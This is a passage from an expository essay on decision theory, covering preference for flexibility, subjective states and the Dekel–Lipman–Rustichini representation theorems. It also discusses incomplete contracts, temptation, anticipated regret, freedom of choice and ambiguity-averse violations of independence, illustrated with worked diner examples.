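| Ordinal | Strictly increasing in every state | Weak independence, monotonicity |
| Additive, weights of either sign | Weighted sum | Independence, L continuity |
| Additive, positive weights | Weighted sum | Independence, monotonicity |

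These are the theorems as corrected in 2007. The correction added the axiom of L continuity alongside ordinary continuity, and neither implies the other. Weak independence applies the independence axiom only when one menu contains the other, and its corrected form covers indifference as well as strict preference.

The weak representation is general enough to include the cautious diner who judges a menu by its worst state, even though Kreps's axioms exclude that diner. So an agent can violate monotonicity and independence and still have a unique list of tastes.

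Lotteries also let us test whether an agent adds utilities across states, which is impossible in Kreps's model. The earlier agent, which multiplies its best utilities in *c*'s state and *d*'s state and then adds its best utility in *e*'s state, is indifferent between committing to *c* and committing to *d*, since each has a value of 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. Committing to an even chance of the two gives it a utility of 1½ in both *c*'s state and *d*'s state, for a value of 1½ × 1½ + 1 = 3¼. An agent that adds would be indifferent among all three commitments. Dekel and colleagues proved that if any additive representation exists, then every weak representation of the same ranking is additive too, apart from a change in the scale on which *V* measures value.

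### How much depends on expected utility

If tastes need not obey expected utility, other lists can fit the same ranking. Dekel and colleagues partly address this problem by showing that the expected-utility list is the shortest among representations with a strictly increasing aggregator. If that list is finite, any different list in this class is strictly longer.

For a fixed lottery β, each taste on the expected-utility list defines a menu of all the lotteries it ranks no higher than β. Adding any other lottery to this menu makes the agent strictly better off, because the best available option improves under that taste and gets no worse under any other. A rival list with finitely many tastes can reproduce this pattern only if one of its tastes has, at some utility level, exactly the same cutoff between lotteries inside and outside the menu. Different expected-utility tastes have different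 cutoffs through β, so the rival list needs a separate taste for each.

This defence does not extend to the weak representation. A diner might be equally happy with fish or steak but hate not knowing which she will get. She judges a lottery by the probability of fish or the probability of steak, whichever is larger. Her taste is settled, and a combined menu is never worth more to her than the better of its parts. But her taste does not obey expected utility, so the weak representation gives her two states, one in which she wants fish and one in which she wants steak, with an aggregator that picks the larger utility. We therefore can't treat a list with several tastes as evidence of uncertainty unless we also know something about the aggregator.

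### From menus to functions

The geometric argument shows that at most one list exists. To show that one exists, Dekel and colleagues start with every conceivable expected-utility taste and discard the ones they don't need.

A taste is a list of *K* numbers, the utilities of the *K* prizes. The zero point and the unit of utility are arbitrary, so we can require the numbers to sum to zero and their squares to sum to one. For three prizes, the tastes that remain form a circle, with one taste for each direction in which utility can increase across the triangle. The *support function* of a menu records the best expected utility that the menu offers to each taste:

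σₓ(*s*) = max β · *s*,

where β · *s* is the expected utility of the lottery β under the taste *s*, and the maximum runs over the lotteries in *x*.

Because the agent is indifferent to randomization and its ranking is continuous, we need to consider only menus that contain all their mixtures and their boundaries. Any such menu can be rebuilt from its support function, so the two contain the same information. To rebuild it, we draw each taste's indifference line at the level given by the support function and keep the lotteries that lie on or below every line. Larger menus have higher support functions, and the support function of a mixture of two menus is the same mixture of their support functions.

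A ranking of menus is thus also a ranking of functions on the circle. This already gives a weak representation, but it includes many tastes the agent never uses. Once we discard these, the remaining tastes are the subjective states.

Independence allows us to choose *V* so that the value of a mixture of two menus is the corresponding average of their values. *V* is then linear in the menus' support functions. If we can extend it to all continuous functions on the circle while keeping it linear and continuous, then by the Riesz representation theorem it is the integral of the function against some measure μ, which gives the additive formula. If the agent also satisfies monotonicity, higher functions get higher values, so μ is never negative.

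### The 2007 corrigendum

The economist Christopher Chambers was the first to point out a mistake in the extension to all continuous functions. In a 2007 corrigendum with Todd Sarver, Dekel and colleagues explained that their original proof had assumed, without justification, that the extended rule was continuous. The extension takes the difference between two support functions and may magnify it by any factor. The difference in value between two menus must therefore be at most proportional to the distance between them. This property, known as Lipschitz continuity, is stronger than requiring similar menus to have similar values.

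They also constructed an agent that satisfies all the original axioms but has no additive representation. The agent considers a sequence of tastes that approach some taste *s*\*, with the *n*th taste at a distance of 1/*n*² from it. For each taste in the sequence, the agent adds the menu's best utility under that taste and subtracts its best utility under *s*\*. The total is always finite, because each difference is at most 1/*n*² and these bounds have a finite sum. But the agent subtracts the utility under *s*\* infinitely many times, so an additive representation would have to give *s*\* an infinite negative weight, which no measure can do.

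The new axiom, L continuity, excludes this agent. It requires two menus *x*\* and *x*₋, which we can think of as the best and the worst, and a number *N* > 0, such that if *x* and *y* are at most ε apart and ε < 1/*N*, then

(1 − *N*ε)*x* + *N*ε*x*\* is at least as good as (1 − *N*ε)*y* + *N*ε*x*₋.

If *x* is slightly worse than *y*, we can make up the difference by mixing a little of the best menu into *x* and a little of the worst into *y*, in amounts proportional to the distance between *x* and *y*.

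The additive theorem doesn't need the extra axiom, L continuity, for agents that satisfy monotonicity. Dekel and colleagues show this by taking *x*\* to be the menu of all lotteries, *x*₋ the menu containing only the lottery that gives every prize the same probability, and *N* the number of prizes. The improved version of *x* then contains the worsened version of *y*, so by monotonicity it is at least as good. The theorem doesn't need L continuity for agents with finitely many states either. The error therefore affects only agents that sometimes want commitment and have infinitely many states. The theorem still holds for agents that value flexibility, who matter most here.

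The corrigendum also repaired the ordinal theorem, using a counterexample from Jacob Sagi. There are three prizes and two tastes:

| Prize | Taste 1 | Taste 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 0 |
| *b* | 0 | 1 |
| *c* | 2 | 2 |

Suppose an agent values a menu by multiplying the menu's best utilities under the two tastes. The agent is indifferent between {*a*} and {*a*, *b*} because both are worth 0, even though adding *b* improves the best utility under taste 2. No strictly increasing aggregator allows this indifference, and because the list of tastes is unique, no other list would allow it either. If we mix both menus half and half with {*c*}, they are worth 1 and 1½, so the agent is no longer indifferent. The original weak independence axiom permitted this change because it covered only strict preferences. The corrected version requires that if the agent is indifferent to adding options to a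 menu, it remains indifferent between the original and enlarged menus after we mix both with a third.

### Comparing agents, and wanting fewer options

Because the list of tastes is unique, we can compare agents by their lists. Dekel and colleagues call one agent more uncertain than another if it cares about every addition to a menu that the other cares about. They proved that the more uncertain agent's list then contains every taste on the other's list. In the example with *c*, *d* and *e*, an agent with all six states is more uncertain than one with only the *s* states or only the *t* states. The two agents with three states are not comparable, because each cares about an addition to which the other is indifferent.

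This comparison doesn't depend on how much weight an agent gives each taste. A taste is on the agent's list whether its weight is tiny or very large. We can therefore say that one agent allows for more kinds of future than another, but not that it gives them more weight.

None of this requires larger menus to be better. An agent may want to commit itself for strategic reasons, because it expects temptation, or because long menus are tiring to read. The additive representation then gives some states negative weight, which means that the agent, looking ahead, would rather not get what it will want in them. For example, a dieter might have these two states:

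| Dish | Calm | Craving |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | 3 | 0 |
| Cake | 1 | 2 |

If she values a menu at its best utility in the calm state minus its best utility in the craving state, {salad} is worth 3, {salad, cake} is worth 3 − 2 = 1 and {cake} is worth 1 − 2 = −1. She would therefore choose a restaurant without cake. An agent can have several craving states, such as one for sweet snacks and another for salty ones, along with ordinary states in which it values flexibility.

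With menus of definite options, we can't identify the states. Dekel and colleagues give an example of a ranking with two additive representations, one with four states and one with three, where the same taste must have a positive weight in the first and a negative weight in the second. With lotteries, the signs of the weights are unique. If the agent's ranking satisfies independence, each state either always makes the agent want flexibility or always makes it want commitment. Under the weak representation, the same state may do either, depending on the menus.

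### Nehring's lotteries over menus

Nehring found another way to get a unique list of subjective states. In his model, the agent chooses among acts that yield menus, and if it obeys Savage's axioms, we can treat each act as a lottery over menus. The agent learns which menu it has before choosing from it, and the menus contain definite options rather than lotteries.

Expected utility does not apply to a menu without lotteries, so Nehring did not require it. He instead allowed each taste only two utility levels, 0 and 1, so that in each state some options are acceptable and the rest are not. Kreps's construction also used states with only two levels, but it left us a lot of freedom in choosing the size of the upper level. Lotteries over menus remove this freedom, because they show how much better one menu is than another. Dekel and colleagues report in their survey that exactly one additive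 representation of this kind exists.

Preferences over lotteries distinguish the agents that prefer longer menus. With the *s* states, menus of one, two and three items are worth 1, 2 and 3, so the agent is indifferent between a two-item menu and an even chance of a one-item or three-item menu. With the *t* states, they are worth 3, 5 and 6, so the agent prefers the two-item menu, because 5 is more than the even chance's expected value of 4½. In Nehring's representation, the agent with the *s* states keeps its three states, while the agent with the *t* states needs six of equal weight: three in which only one option is acceptable and three in which two are.

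Six is twice as many as the *t* table has, and Dekel and colleagues remark that Nehring's lists are typically not the shortest possible. Each method finds a unique list, but the two lists differ for the same agent because the methods start from different assumptions about what a taste can be. This is a good reason not to read either list too literally as an inventory of what the agent has in mind.

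Nehring's 1996 working paper, *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework*, also applies the theorem to agents that value freedom of choice for its own sake. The states then stand for different attributes that make a menu worth having, and the agent need not be uncertain about anything. Epstein and Seo (2009), in *Subjective states*, studied lotteries over menus with other assumptions about tastes and showed that the list of states is still unique in one sense.

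### Why the probabilities are still missing

Even when the list of tastes is unique, we do not know how likely the agent thinks each one is. As in Kreps's model, we can double a state's weight and halve its utilities without changing the value of any menu. A diner may care a lot about having steak available because she thinks she will probably want it, or because she thinks she probably won't but would be miserable if she did and couldn't have it.

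Savage could separate probability from utility because he assumed that a consequence is worth the same in every state. Under that assumption, an agent that would rather win a prize if it rains than if it doesn't must think rain is more likely than no rain. But flexibility is valuable only if the worth of an option changes from state to state, so we can't make the same assumption about the options on a menu.

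Dekel and colleagues suggested using money to measure the probabilities of the subjective states. Suppose a diner doesn't know what she will want to eat but knows how much she will value money. We could offer her a discount on fish alone, too small to change what she orders in any state. The discount is worth its full value times the probability that she will order fish. If she likes it exactly as much as an even chance of the same discount on every dish, that probability is one half. They left open which axioms would justify the method.

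Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, instead lets the menu depend on an event that everyone can observe. In his example, a retailer signs a contract with a supplier today and will order a quantity tomorrow. By then the retailer will know whether demand is high or low, but the supplier will not. Both will see whether consumer confidence is high or low, so the contract can offer one menu of quantities if confidence is high and another if it is low. The retailer values a contract *g* at

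*V*(*g*) = Σ φ(*i*) Σ μᵢ(*s*) max *U*ₛ(*q*),

where φ(*i*) is the probability of confidence level *i*, μᵢ(*s*) is the probability of demand *s* given that level, and the maximum runs over the quantities *q* that the contract allows. Confidence affects the retailer's beliefs about demand, but not what a quantity is worth once demand is known.

To find these beliefs, we put two lotteries on the menu. Both yield either a large or a small order, but one is more likely to yield the large order, and the retailer will pick it if demand is high. We then raise this lottery's chance of a large order, either only when confidence is high or only when it is low. The retailer benefits from the increase only if demand is high, and each added percentage point is then worth the same at both levels of confidence. So when the retailer says how large an increase at one level would match a given increase at the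 other, the utilities cancel and we learn the ratio of the probabilities.

Suppose high and low confidence are equally likely, and an improvement of one point when confidence is high is as good as three points when it is low. High demand must then be three times as likely under high confidence as under low. If we run the same test on the other lottery, which the retailer picks when demand is low, we might find that low demand is three times as likely under low confidence as under high. The only beliefs that fit both results are that high demand has a probability of 75 percent when confidence is high and 25 percent when it is low.

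If confidence did not affect demand, both ratios would be one and any belief would fit. The method therefore needs observable events that are informative enough about the agent's tastes. Sadowski states this as an axiom: if adding menu *A* to menu *B* is valuable in some observable state, then the agent must not be indifferent between *A* and *B* in at least one observable state. He proved that, given the formula and the probabilities φ, the beliefs are unique exactly when the axiom holds. The axiom also implies at least as many observable states as tastes. If we do not know φ, we can derive it too, provided that the agent ranks some options, such as a dollar and nothing, the same way in every observable state.

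This is a demanding condition if the tastes stand for contingencies that the agent has not foreseen, since something the agent can describe must change the odds of things it can't. Where the condition holds, we can meaningfully say that two parties to a contract share beliefs about each other's future tastes, which Kreps's model does not allow. There are other ways to identify the probabilities. For example, *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) combines the agent's ranking of menus with data on what the agent later picks from them.

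Sadowski's method also assumes that the agent's utilities do not vary with the observable state, which choices between contracts cannot test. He shows that if they do vary, some formula in which only the agent's beliefs vary will predict the same choices. Suppose the retailer actually gains twice as much from a large order in high demand when confidence is high, perhaps because customers then also buy more expensive goods. It would give the same answers as before if it believed that high demand was about 86 percent likely under high confidence and 57 percent likely under low confidence. We would still conclude that its beliefs were 75 and 25 percent.

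## Does wanting a larger menu show a failure to foresee, or something else?

With lotteries on the menu, we can work out a unique list of future tastes that the agent acts as if it expects, but not why it acts that way. A diner may want both fish and steak on the menu because she knows her own moods, or because she suspects that something she hasn't thought of will change her mind. She may also like having a choice.

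### What the states might stand for

Kreps's reading is strongest for an agent that still wants flexibility after writing a contract that covers everything it can describe. The agent can't name the events it has left out, but it can consider how well each option might turn out, which is all it ultimately cares about. So choices that can be explained by a list of possible payoffs are roughly what we should expect from a sensible agent that knows it has overlooked something.

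Much of the later literature treats the states as ordinary uncertainty about future tastes. The diner in Ahn and Sarver doesn't know whether she will want a salad or a steak, but she has thought of both possibilities and could describe either. This interpretation is simpler because it explains the same choices without assuming that she has overlooked anything. Epstein and colleagues adopt it for the model with lotteries because a formula that averages over a set of tastes suggests an agent who has those tastes in mind.

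For Kreps, a taste on the agent's list may stand for an event that the agent could not name. Ahn and Sarver instead consider a taste more likely to be unforeseen if it is missing from the list and turns up later, when the agent chooses from the menu.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini do not take a side on whether wanting a larger menu shows a failure to foresee. They compare their theorem to Savage's. John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight had argued that people treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones. Savage then showed which choices fit an agent that has definite probabilities in mind. This helped both sides, because his supporters could argue that sensible people choose that way, while Daniel Ellsberg could look for sensible choices that break the axioms. Dekel and colleagues thought it too early to say whether their own theorem would serve to defend subjective states or become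 a target for critics. They dropped the phrase "unforeseen contingencies" from the title of their paper and mostly wrote about "subjective contingencies" instead.

### Two diners with the same ranking

An example shows why it is hard to do better than this. Maya and Jonas are each booking a restaurant for a dinner several months away. Maya knows she is equally likely to be rested or tired, and that she likes fish when rested and steak when tired. Jonas normally wants fish, but at about one dinner in five, something he hadn't thought of, different each time, has made steak a much better choice. He expects this to continue and has no idea what the next surprise will be.

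| Dish | Maya, rested (1/2) | Maya, tired (1/2) | Jonas, nothing comes up (4/5) | Jonas, something comes up (1/5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Steak | 0 | 6 | 0 | 15 |

For Maya, fish alone is worth half of 8 plus half of 2, which is 5. Steak alone is worth 3, and a menu with both is worth half of 8 plus half of 6, which is 7. For Jonas, fish alone is worth 5, steak alone is worth a fifth of 15, which is 3, and a menu with both is worth 4 + 3 = 7.

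Adding lotteries doesn't separate Maya from Jonas. An even chance of fish or steak is worth 4 to each on its own, and a menu with fish and this lottery is worth 6 to each. They agree about every other menu too, because multiplying each utility by its probability gives the same numbers for both. Maya's common and fairly mild mood therefore has the same effect on how a menu is valued as Jonas's rare and drastic surprise.

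Suppose Ruth has no payoffs or probabilities in mind. Over the years she has learned to avoid restaurants with short menus, and her habits happen to produce the same ranking as Maya's. The formula describes her choices as well as it describes Maya's, but it describes her thinking poorly.

Kreps accepted this. According to Epstein and colleagues, he suggested in 1992 that his formula could also represent an agent that doesn't foresee the states, and that nobody could tell the two interpretations apart by observing only choices between menus. This is a large concession, because Kreps proposed menus as a way to detect unforeseen contingencies. His argument therefore depends on what else we know about the agent, such as which events it can describe and write into a contract.

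### Agents that want no flexibility

Not valuing flexibility doesn't show full foresight either. Leo likes fish, and it has never occurred to him that he might want anything else, so he is indifferent between a restaurant that serves only fish and one that serves fish and steak. So is a diner who has considered every possibility and correctly concluded that she will want fish. Because both rank the menus the same way, Leo's ranking wouldn't reveal that he had failed to foresee a need for steak.

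A naively unaware agent like Leo may still want flexibility because of things he has thought of, but not because of what he has missed. Hal, for example, wanted flexibility because of the prices of the two phones he knew.

An agent's desire for flexibility therefore depends on how much it suspects it has overlooked, and that suspicion may be inaccurate. Someone who has often been surprised may want more flexibility than someone who knows much less but has been lucky so far.

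### Why the reading matters for contracts

Although Maya, Jonas and Ruth book the same restaurants, they couldn't all sign the same contracts. Maskin and Tirole (1999) argued in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that, under fairly general conditions, people who can forecast their possible payoffs lose nothing by being unable to describe the events that will cause them.

In their simplest example, a seller will supply one unit of a good to a buyer, but neither can say today what kind of good the buyer will need. The right good will be worth *v* to the buyer, and any other will be worth nothing. They can still sign a contract that doesn't describe the good. When the time comes, the seller describes a good, and the buyer either accepts it and pays *v* or refuses it and pays nothing. The seller therefore earns money only by offering the right good. If *v* is 100 and the good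 costs 60 to make, the seller makes a profit of 40, which the two can share through a payment when they sign.

This is easy because everybody knows *v* in advance. Maskin (2002) works through a harder case in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*. The seller does research that raises the good's value, and the buyer develops an input that lowers the seller's costs. Both will observe the value and the cost, but neither can prove them to a court. Under the contract, the buyer reports the value, the seller reports the cost, and the price equals the sum of the two reports plus a constant.

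If the reports are honest, the seller receives every extra dollar of value the research creates, and the buyer saves every dollar the input takes off the cost, so both have a reason to invest the efficient amount. But the buyer would like to understate the value to pay less.

The contract deals with this by letting the seller challenge the report. Suppose the good is worth 100 to the buyer, who reports 80. After a challenge, the buyer pays the seller a fine and must then choose between buying the good for 90 and not trading. A buyer who valued it at 80 would refuse to pay 90. This buyer accepts, which shows that the report was false. If the buyer refuses, the challenge has failed, and the seller pays a fine twice as large. With large enough fines, it is in the seller's interest to challenge only false reports, so the buyer reports honestly. A similar procedure gives the seller a reason to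 report the cost honestly.

The seller's double fine has to go to an outsider, because if it went to the buyer, the buyer could profit by turning down the good and making a justified challenge fail. But the buyer and seller would rather tear up the contract and share the money than hand it to an outsider. Maskin's solution, which works if the parties dislike risk, is to replace the fine with a large bet. The seller either pays the buyer some amount *g* or receives *g* from the buyer, with equal probability. A risk-neutral buyer gains nothing from the bet on average, but a risk-averse seller will want to avoid it.

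Some contracts do work less well when the parties can't describe events, even if they foresee every payoff. Maskin and Tirole imagine a worker who makes a widget that turns out blue if he worked hard and red if he didn't. Nobody cares about the colour. If the parties had foreseen it, they could have agreed to pay him only for a blue widget, which would reward effort without exposing him to risk. If they didn't foresee it, his pay has to depend on the widget's quality, which is partly luck. They can't ask about the colour afterwards, because by then it doesn't affect anyone's preferences, so nobody has a reason to tell the truth. Maskin and Tirole add that hardly any of the models economists had used to explain incomplete contracts have features like this.

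The parties do need a forecast of the possible values and costs, including how their investments will affect the probabilities, and Maskin and Tirole assume that they share one. Two people like Jonas might share such a forecast, since Jonas knows how often surprises happen and how much they matter. Ruth couldn't, because she only acts as if she had payoffs in mind and so has none to put into the contract.

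Dekel and colleagues were ambivalent about how much this helps to explain incomplete contracts. In their survey, they say it is unreasonable to assume that agents with unforeseen contingencies forecast payoffs correctly, but that dropping the assumption seems unlikely to have interesting consequences. Maskin conceded that real people may not be able to make such forecasts, and said economists had yet to develop a useful model of people who can't. For now, whether being unable to describe events limits what two parties can achieve depends partly on what they have in mind, which their choices between menus don't reveal.

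### Temptation

So far, the diners have cared only about what they will eat. Other motives can make a menu more or less attractive even if the agent is sure what is best. One is temptation. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer 2001) gives the example of someone choosing where to have lunch. In the morning she wants a vegetarian meal, but she knows she will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. She prefers a vegetarian restaurant to one that serves both, because resisting the hamburger would take effort.

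In their model, *u* is the utility of an option if she can commit to it in advance, and *t* measures how tempting it is (they write *v* for this). A menu *A* is worth

*V*(*A*) = max [*u*(*x*) + *t*(*x*)] − max *t*(*y*),

where both *x* and *y* range over the items in *A*. She chooses the item with the highest sum of *u* and *t*. The cost of self-control is the difference between the temptation of the most tempting item and that of the item she chooses.

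Suppose that *u* is 5 for the vegetarian meal and 2 for the hamburger, and that *t* is 0 for the vegetarian meal and 2 for the hamburger. The vegetarian meal alone is worth 5 and the hamburger alone is worth 2. If both are on the menu, she chooses the vegetarian meal, but resisting the hamburger subtracts 2, so the menu is worth 3. If the hamburger's *t* were 4, resisting it would leave her with only 1. She would give in, and the combined menu would be worth 2, the same as the hamburger alone.

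Under this formula, a combined menu is never better than the better of its two parts or worse than the worse one, a property Gul and Pesendorfer call *set betweenness*. They prove that a ranking that meets the usual conditions of order, continuity and independence can be represented by the formula exactly when it also satisfies set betweenness. Maya's ranking does not, because she values fish and steak together at 7 but neither fish nor steak alone at more than 5.

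Set betweenness holds because only the most tempting item on a menu matters. It fails if temptations add up. Suppose a dieter values a salad at 5, and resisting cake or crisps alone reduces that value by 2. A menu of salad and either temptation is then worth 3 to her. If she has to resist both at once, a menu with all three is worth 1, less than either smaller menu. Partly for reasons like this, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* that set betweenness excludes plausible kinds of temptation.

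Gul and Pesendorfer also mention random temptation, which can look like a preference for flexibility. A diner might eat curry half the time and a hamburger half the time when offered only those two, and split evenly between salad and cake when offered only those. Offered all four, she eats curry half the time and salad half the time. If she thinks the curry and the salad are the better meals, she may well prefer the long menu to either short one, as Maya would. But she would be at least as happy to commit to whichever of curry and salad she likes better, whereas Maya would rather have both fish and steak on the menu than commit to either.

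This suggests comparing a menu with each of its items, as well as with the smaller menus it contains. Dekel and colleagues use a similar idea in their 2009 paper, where the axiom *desire for commitment* requires every menu to contain an item that the agent would rather commit to than keep the whole menu. If an agent prefers a menu to each of its items, temptation alone can't explain the preference.

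An agent can also have both motives. If a diner might want cake for good reasons and might also have to resist it, the two effects can cancel out and leave her indifferent to having it on the menu. Her indifference would then reveal neither the uncertainty nor the temptation, though we could separate them by looking at her preferences over enough menus of lotteries.

### Anticipated regret

A person who is unsure what she will want may also prefer a shorter menu because she expects to regret her choice. Sarver (2008), in *Anticipating Regret*, gives the example of a diner who has two equally likely tastes:

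| Dish | Taste 1 | Taste 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Beef | 4 | 2 |
| Chicken | 1 | 4 |

Beef alone is worth 3 on average and chicken alone is worth 2½. At a restaurant that serves both, she has to order before she finds out which taste she has, so she orders beef. If she turns out to have taste 2, chicken would have been better by 2 units. Sarver multiplies this shortfall by a number *K* that measures the strength of regret. Since she has taste 2 half of the time, her expected loss from regret is *K*, and the combined menu is worth 3 − *K*. If *K* is ¼, she ranks the combined menu between beef alone and chicken alone. If *K* is 1, the combined menu is worth 2, and she would rather commit to either dish than choose between them.

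If she learned her taste before ordering, she would always get a dish worth 4, so the combined menu would be worth 4 to her and she would want flexibility. The same uncertainty can therefore make larger menus better or worse, depending on when she expects it to end. Jonas also wants steak on the menu only because he expects the surprise to come before he orders. If he expected it after dinner, he would have no use for the extra dish, however sure he was that something would come up.

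Under Sarver's main axiom, *dominance*, if an agent likes committing to *p* at least as much as committing to *q*, then adding *q* to a menu that already contains *p* never makes the menu better for her. She will not choose *q* over *p*, so having *q* available can only give her something to regret. An agent who satisfies this axiom never prefers a menu to committing to the best item on it, however uncertain she is about her future tastes. A preference for short menus is therefore not evidence that an agent knows what she will want.

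A diner who books a restaurant that serves only beef to avoid regret may still regret the booking if she later wants chicken. Sarver argues that choices between menus reveal only the extra regret from choosing an item from the menu. In an extended version of his model, regret about an item has strength *K*₁ and regret about the booking has strength *K*₀, and she ranks menus as if *K* were *K*₁/(1 + *K*₀). If both strengths are 1, her choices look like those of someone with a *K* of ½.

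Regret can also be very hard to tell apart from temptation. In the lunch example, the vegetarian meal was worth 5, the hamburger 2 and the menu with both 3. Suppose instead that the person feels no temptation but has two possible tastes. After weighting by probability, the vegetarian meal is worth 5 and the hamburger 0 under the first taste, and the vegetarian meal is worth 0 and the hamburger 2 under the second. She never regrets ordering the hamburger, but if she orders the vegetarian meal and turns out to have the second taste, she regrets the full difference of 2. Each meal on its own is still worth 5 or 2, as before. With both on the menu, she orders the vegetarian meal, so the menu is worth 5 minus 2 units of regret, which is again 3.

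Sarver proves that if the strength of regret may vary from state to state, any ranking of menus produced by one or more temptations that the agent foresees with certainty can also be explained by regret, and vice versa. Observing what she chooses from the menu doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same choice.

One pattern, in which a person ranks a menu below each of its items alone, does favour regret over temptation. If temptation consists only of the effort of resisting, she can always avoid that effort by giving in, so having a choice shouldn't leave her worse off than every possible commitment. But Sarver points out that she might feel guilty about giving in, and if we count guilt as part of temptation, the pattern no longer distinguishes regret from temptation.

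Buturak and Evren (2017), in *Choice overload and asymmetric regret*, look for regret in later choices instead. Their decision-maker calculates regret for ordinary options as Sarver's does, but doesn't expect to regret choosing a default. Suppose Sarver's diner has a *K* of 1½ and can always eat at home, which is worth 2 to her under either taste. If a restaurant serves only beef, she goes out, because beef is worth 3. If it also serves chicken, the prospect of regret lowers the value of beef to 1½, and she stays at home. Neither Maya's moods nor Jonas's surprises would lead to choosing the default more often when there are more alternatives.

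### Freedom of choice for its own sake

Someone may also want a larger menu because she values having a choice. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three axioms for judging how much freedom a menu offers. All menus with a single option offer equal freedom, since none offers a choice. Two options offer more freedom than one. Adding the same option to two menus that both lack it doesn't change their ranking.

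The only ranking that satisfies these axioms is by number of options, with more options giving more freedom. Suppose there are three dishes. {fish} and {steak} offer equal freedom, so adding chicken to both shows that {fish, chicken} and {steak, chicken} do too, and the same argument shows that all pairs are equal. {fish, steak} offers more freedom than {fish}, so adding chicken to both shows that the full menu offers more than {fish, chicken}. The same reasoning extends to longer menus.

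Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this way of counting naive. Under it, a spoiled piece of fish adds as much freedom as a good steak, and a second brand of mineral water adds as much as a glass of wine.

Both the *s* states and the *t* states explained this ranking earlier. But an agent with this ranking might be certain about the future and value freedom for its own sake, like the agents in Nehring's 1996 paper. The future tastes in the formula would then be a by-product of the mathematics, whether we read them as moods or as unforeseen events. This seems to me a more serious problem for detecting unforeseen contingencies than temptation or regret, which mostly make people want smaller menus.

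Lotteries help to some extent. If an agent counts options, adding a coin flip between fish and steak to a menu that already has both improves the menu, which violates indifference to randomization. Near-duplicates would be another test, because Maya gains nothing from a second, slightly worse piece of fish. But someone who values freedom more thoughtfully might not count coin flips or near-duplicates as real options, and so would pass both tests.

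Maya's later choices are more informative. Imagine a diner who always orders fish when it is available. She values a menu at 10 if it includes fish and 5 if it has only steak, plus 1 for each dish on it. Fish alone is then worth 11, steak alone 6 and both together 12. Like Maya, she prefers the combined menu to either dish alone, but she never orders steak from it. This violates an axiom of Ahn and Sarver, which requires that if adding an option makes a menu strictly better, the agent must sometimes choose that option.

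We would need to watch Jonas for quite a while. He has a one-in-five chance of wanting steak at each dinner, so if his surprises are independent from one dinner to the next, he has about an 11 percent chance of never ordering it in ten dinners. If the surprises he worries about happen once in a lifetime, we may never be able to tell him apart from someone who just likes to have a choice.

The table below lists these motives and the choices that would help tell them apart. It leaves out agents who keep options open to put off the effort of thinking about them. Each pattern describes an agent with only one motive, though real people may have several at once.

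| Motive | Ranking of menus | Other choices that would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about tastes the agent can describe | A menu with two options can be better than either alone | Is content with a contract that names the option for each mood |
| Suspicion that something unlisted may come up | The same | Still wants to keep options open when offered such a contract |
| Unawareness without suspicion | No gain from options that would be useful only in the overlooked event | May start to want those options once someone mentions the event |
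| Temptation | Some item alone is at least as good as the whole menu | Pays to remove an option that she might later choose or struggle to resist |
| Anticipated regret | Adding an option that is no better in advance never helps, and a menu can be worse than each of its items | May choose a default more often as the number of alternatives grows |
| Freedom of choice for its own sake | Longer menus are better, even if the agent is sure what it will choose | Pays for options that it never chooses |

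## Would an agent with an incomplete view of the future obey the axioms?

Maya and Jonas rank menus the same way because each acts as if averaging over a definite list of payoffs. But an agent that knows its list is incomplete may not act that way. If it sometimes makes choices that no such average can explain, those choices might show that it knows its list is incomplete, even though a preference for larger menus doesn't.

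Dekel and colleagues ended their 2001 paper by asking for an example of this kind, a sensible response to unforeseen contingencies that their axioms forbid. They wanted an equivalent of Ellsberg's counterexample to Savage's theory. In one version, an urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but would rather bet on the first urn. No single set of probabilities explains this, because someone who is indifferent between red and black in the second urn should give each a probability of one half, as in the first.

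Someone who has to bet on the second urn can protect herself by tossing a coin. If a stranger draws a ball and hides it, and she then tosses the coin to choose her colour, she has an even chance of winning, whatever the urn contains.

In their 1998 survey, Dekel and colleagues suspected that the lack of such an example was slowing progress in the field, because nobody could say what was wrong with replacing unforeseen events with subjective states. By 2001 they thought the most interesting assumption to drop was that the agent knows every available action, because people also fail to foresee what they could do. Epstein and colleagues took up the request, but they kept that assumption and challenged independence instead.

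The case for independence has two steps. In the first, a coin toss decides whether a diner gets the menu she chose or some third menu. If she sees the result before she orders, the toss shouldn't affect which menu she chooses. In the second, she orders from the mixed menu before the coin lands, and this should be worth as much to her as ordering afterwards.

Dekel and colleagues stress that this is an argument about how a rational agent should choose. But the second step assumes that the agent doesn't care when the coin lands, will know what it wants by the time it orders, and can find this out without effort.

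### An agent that wants the coin tossed late

Nora is booking a dinner several months away. All she can say about the future is that something will happen between now and then. She is indifferent between committing to fish and committing to steak, but she suspects that details she can't name will make one of them a much better choice than the other. Suppose she acts as if there were two ways this could turn out:

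| Dish | Details favour fish | Details favour steak |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 8 | 2 |
| Steak | 2 | 8 |

She has no firm view of how likely each is. She acts as if the probability that the details favour fish could be anything from ¼ to ¾, and she judges each menu by the least favourable of these probabilities. Fish alone is then worth ¼ × 8 + ¾ × 2 = 3½, and so is steak alone. But if she commits to letting a coin decide between them on the night, after everything else has happened, she can expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 2 = 5 whichever way the details turn out. So she has the ranking

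{½ fish + ½ steak} ≻ {fish} ∼ {steak},

where ≻ means "strictly better than" and ∼ means "exactly as good as". Independence forbids this. If {fish} and {steak} are equally good, they should still be equally good after we mix each of them half and half with {steak}. The first mixture is the coin toss and the second is just steak, yet Nora prefers the coin toss.

Epstein and colleagues offer this example in answer to the request. To explain why the timing matters, they compare the agent to someone playing against a malevolent nature, which fills in the missing details in whatever way is worst for her. If the coin lands early, nature sees that Nora will get fish and makes fish a bad choice. If the coin lands only after nature has moved, nature can't spoil both dishes, because what is bad for one is good for the other. Nora needn't believe in such an opponent or be able to describe the details.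 She need only suspect that the two dishes would do badly in different circumstances.

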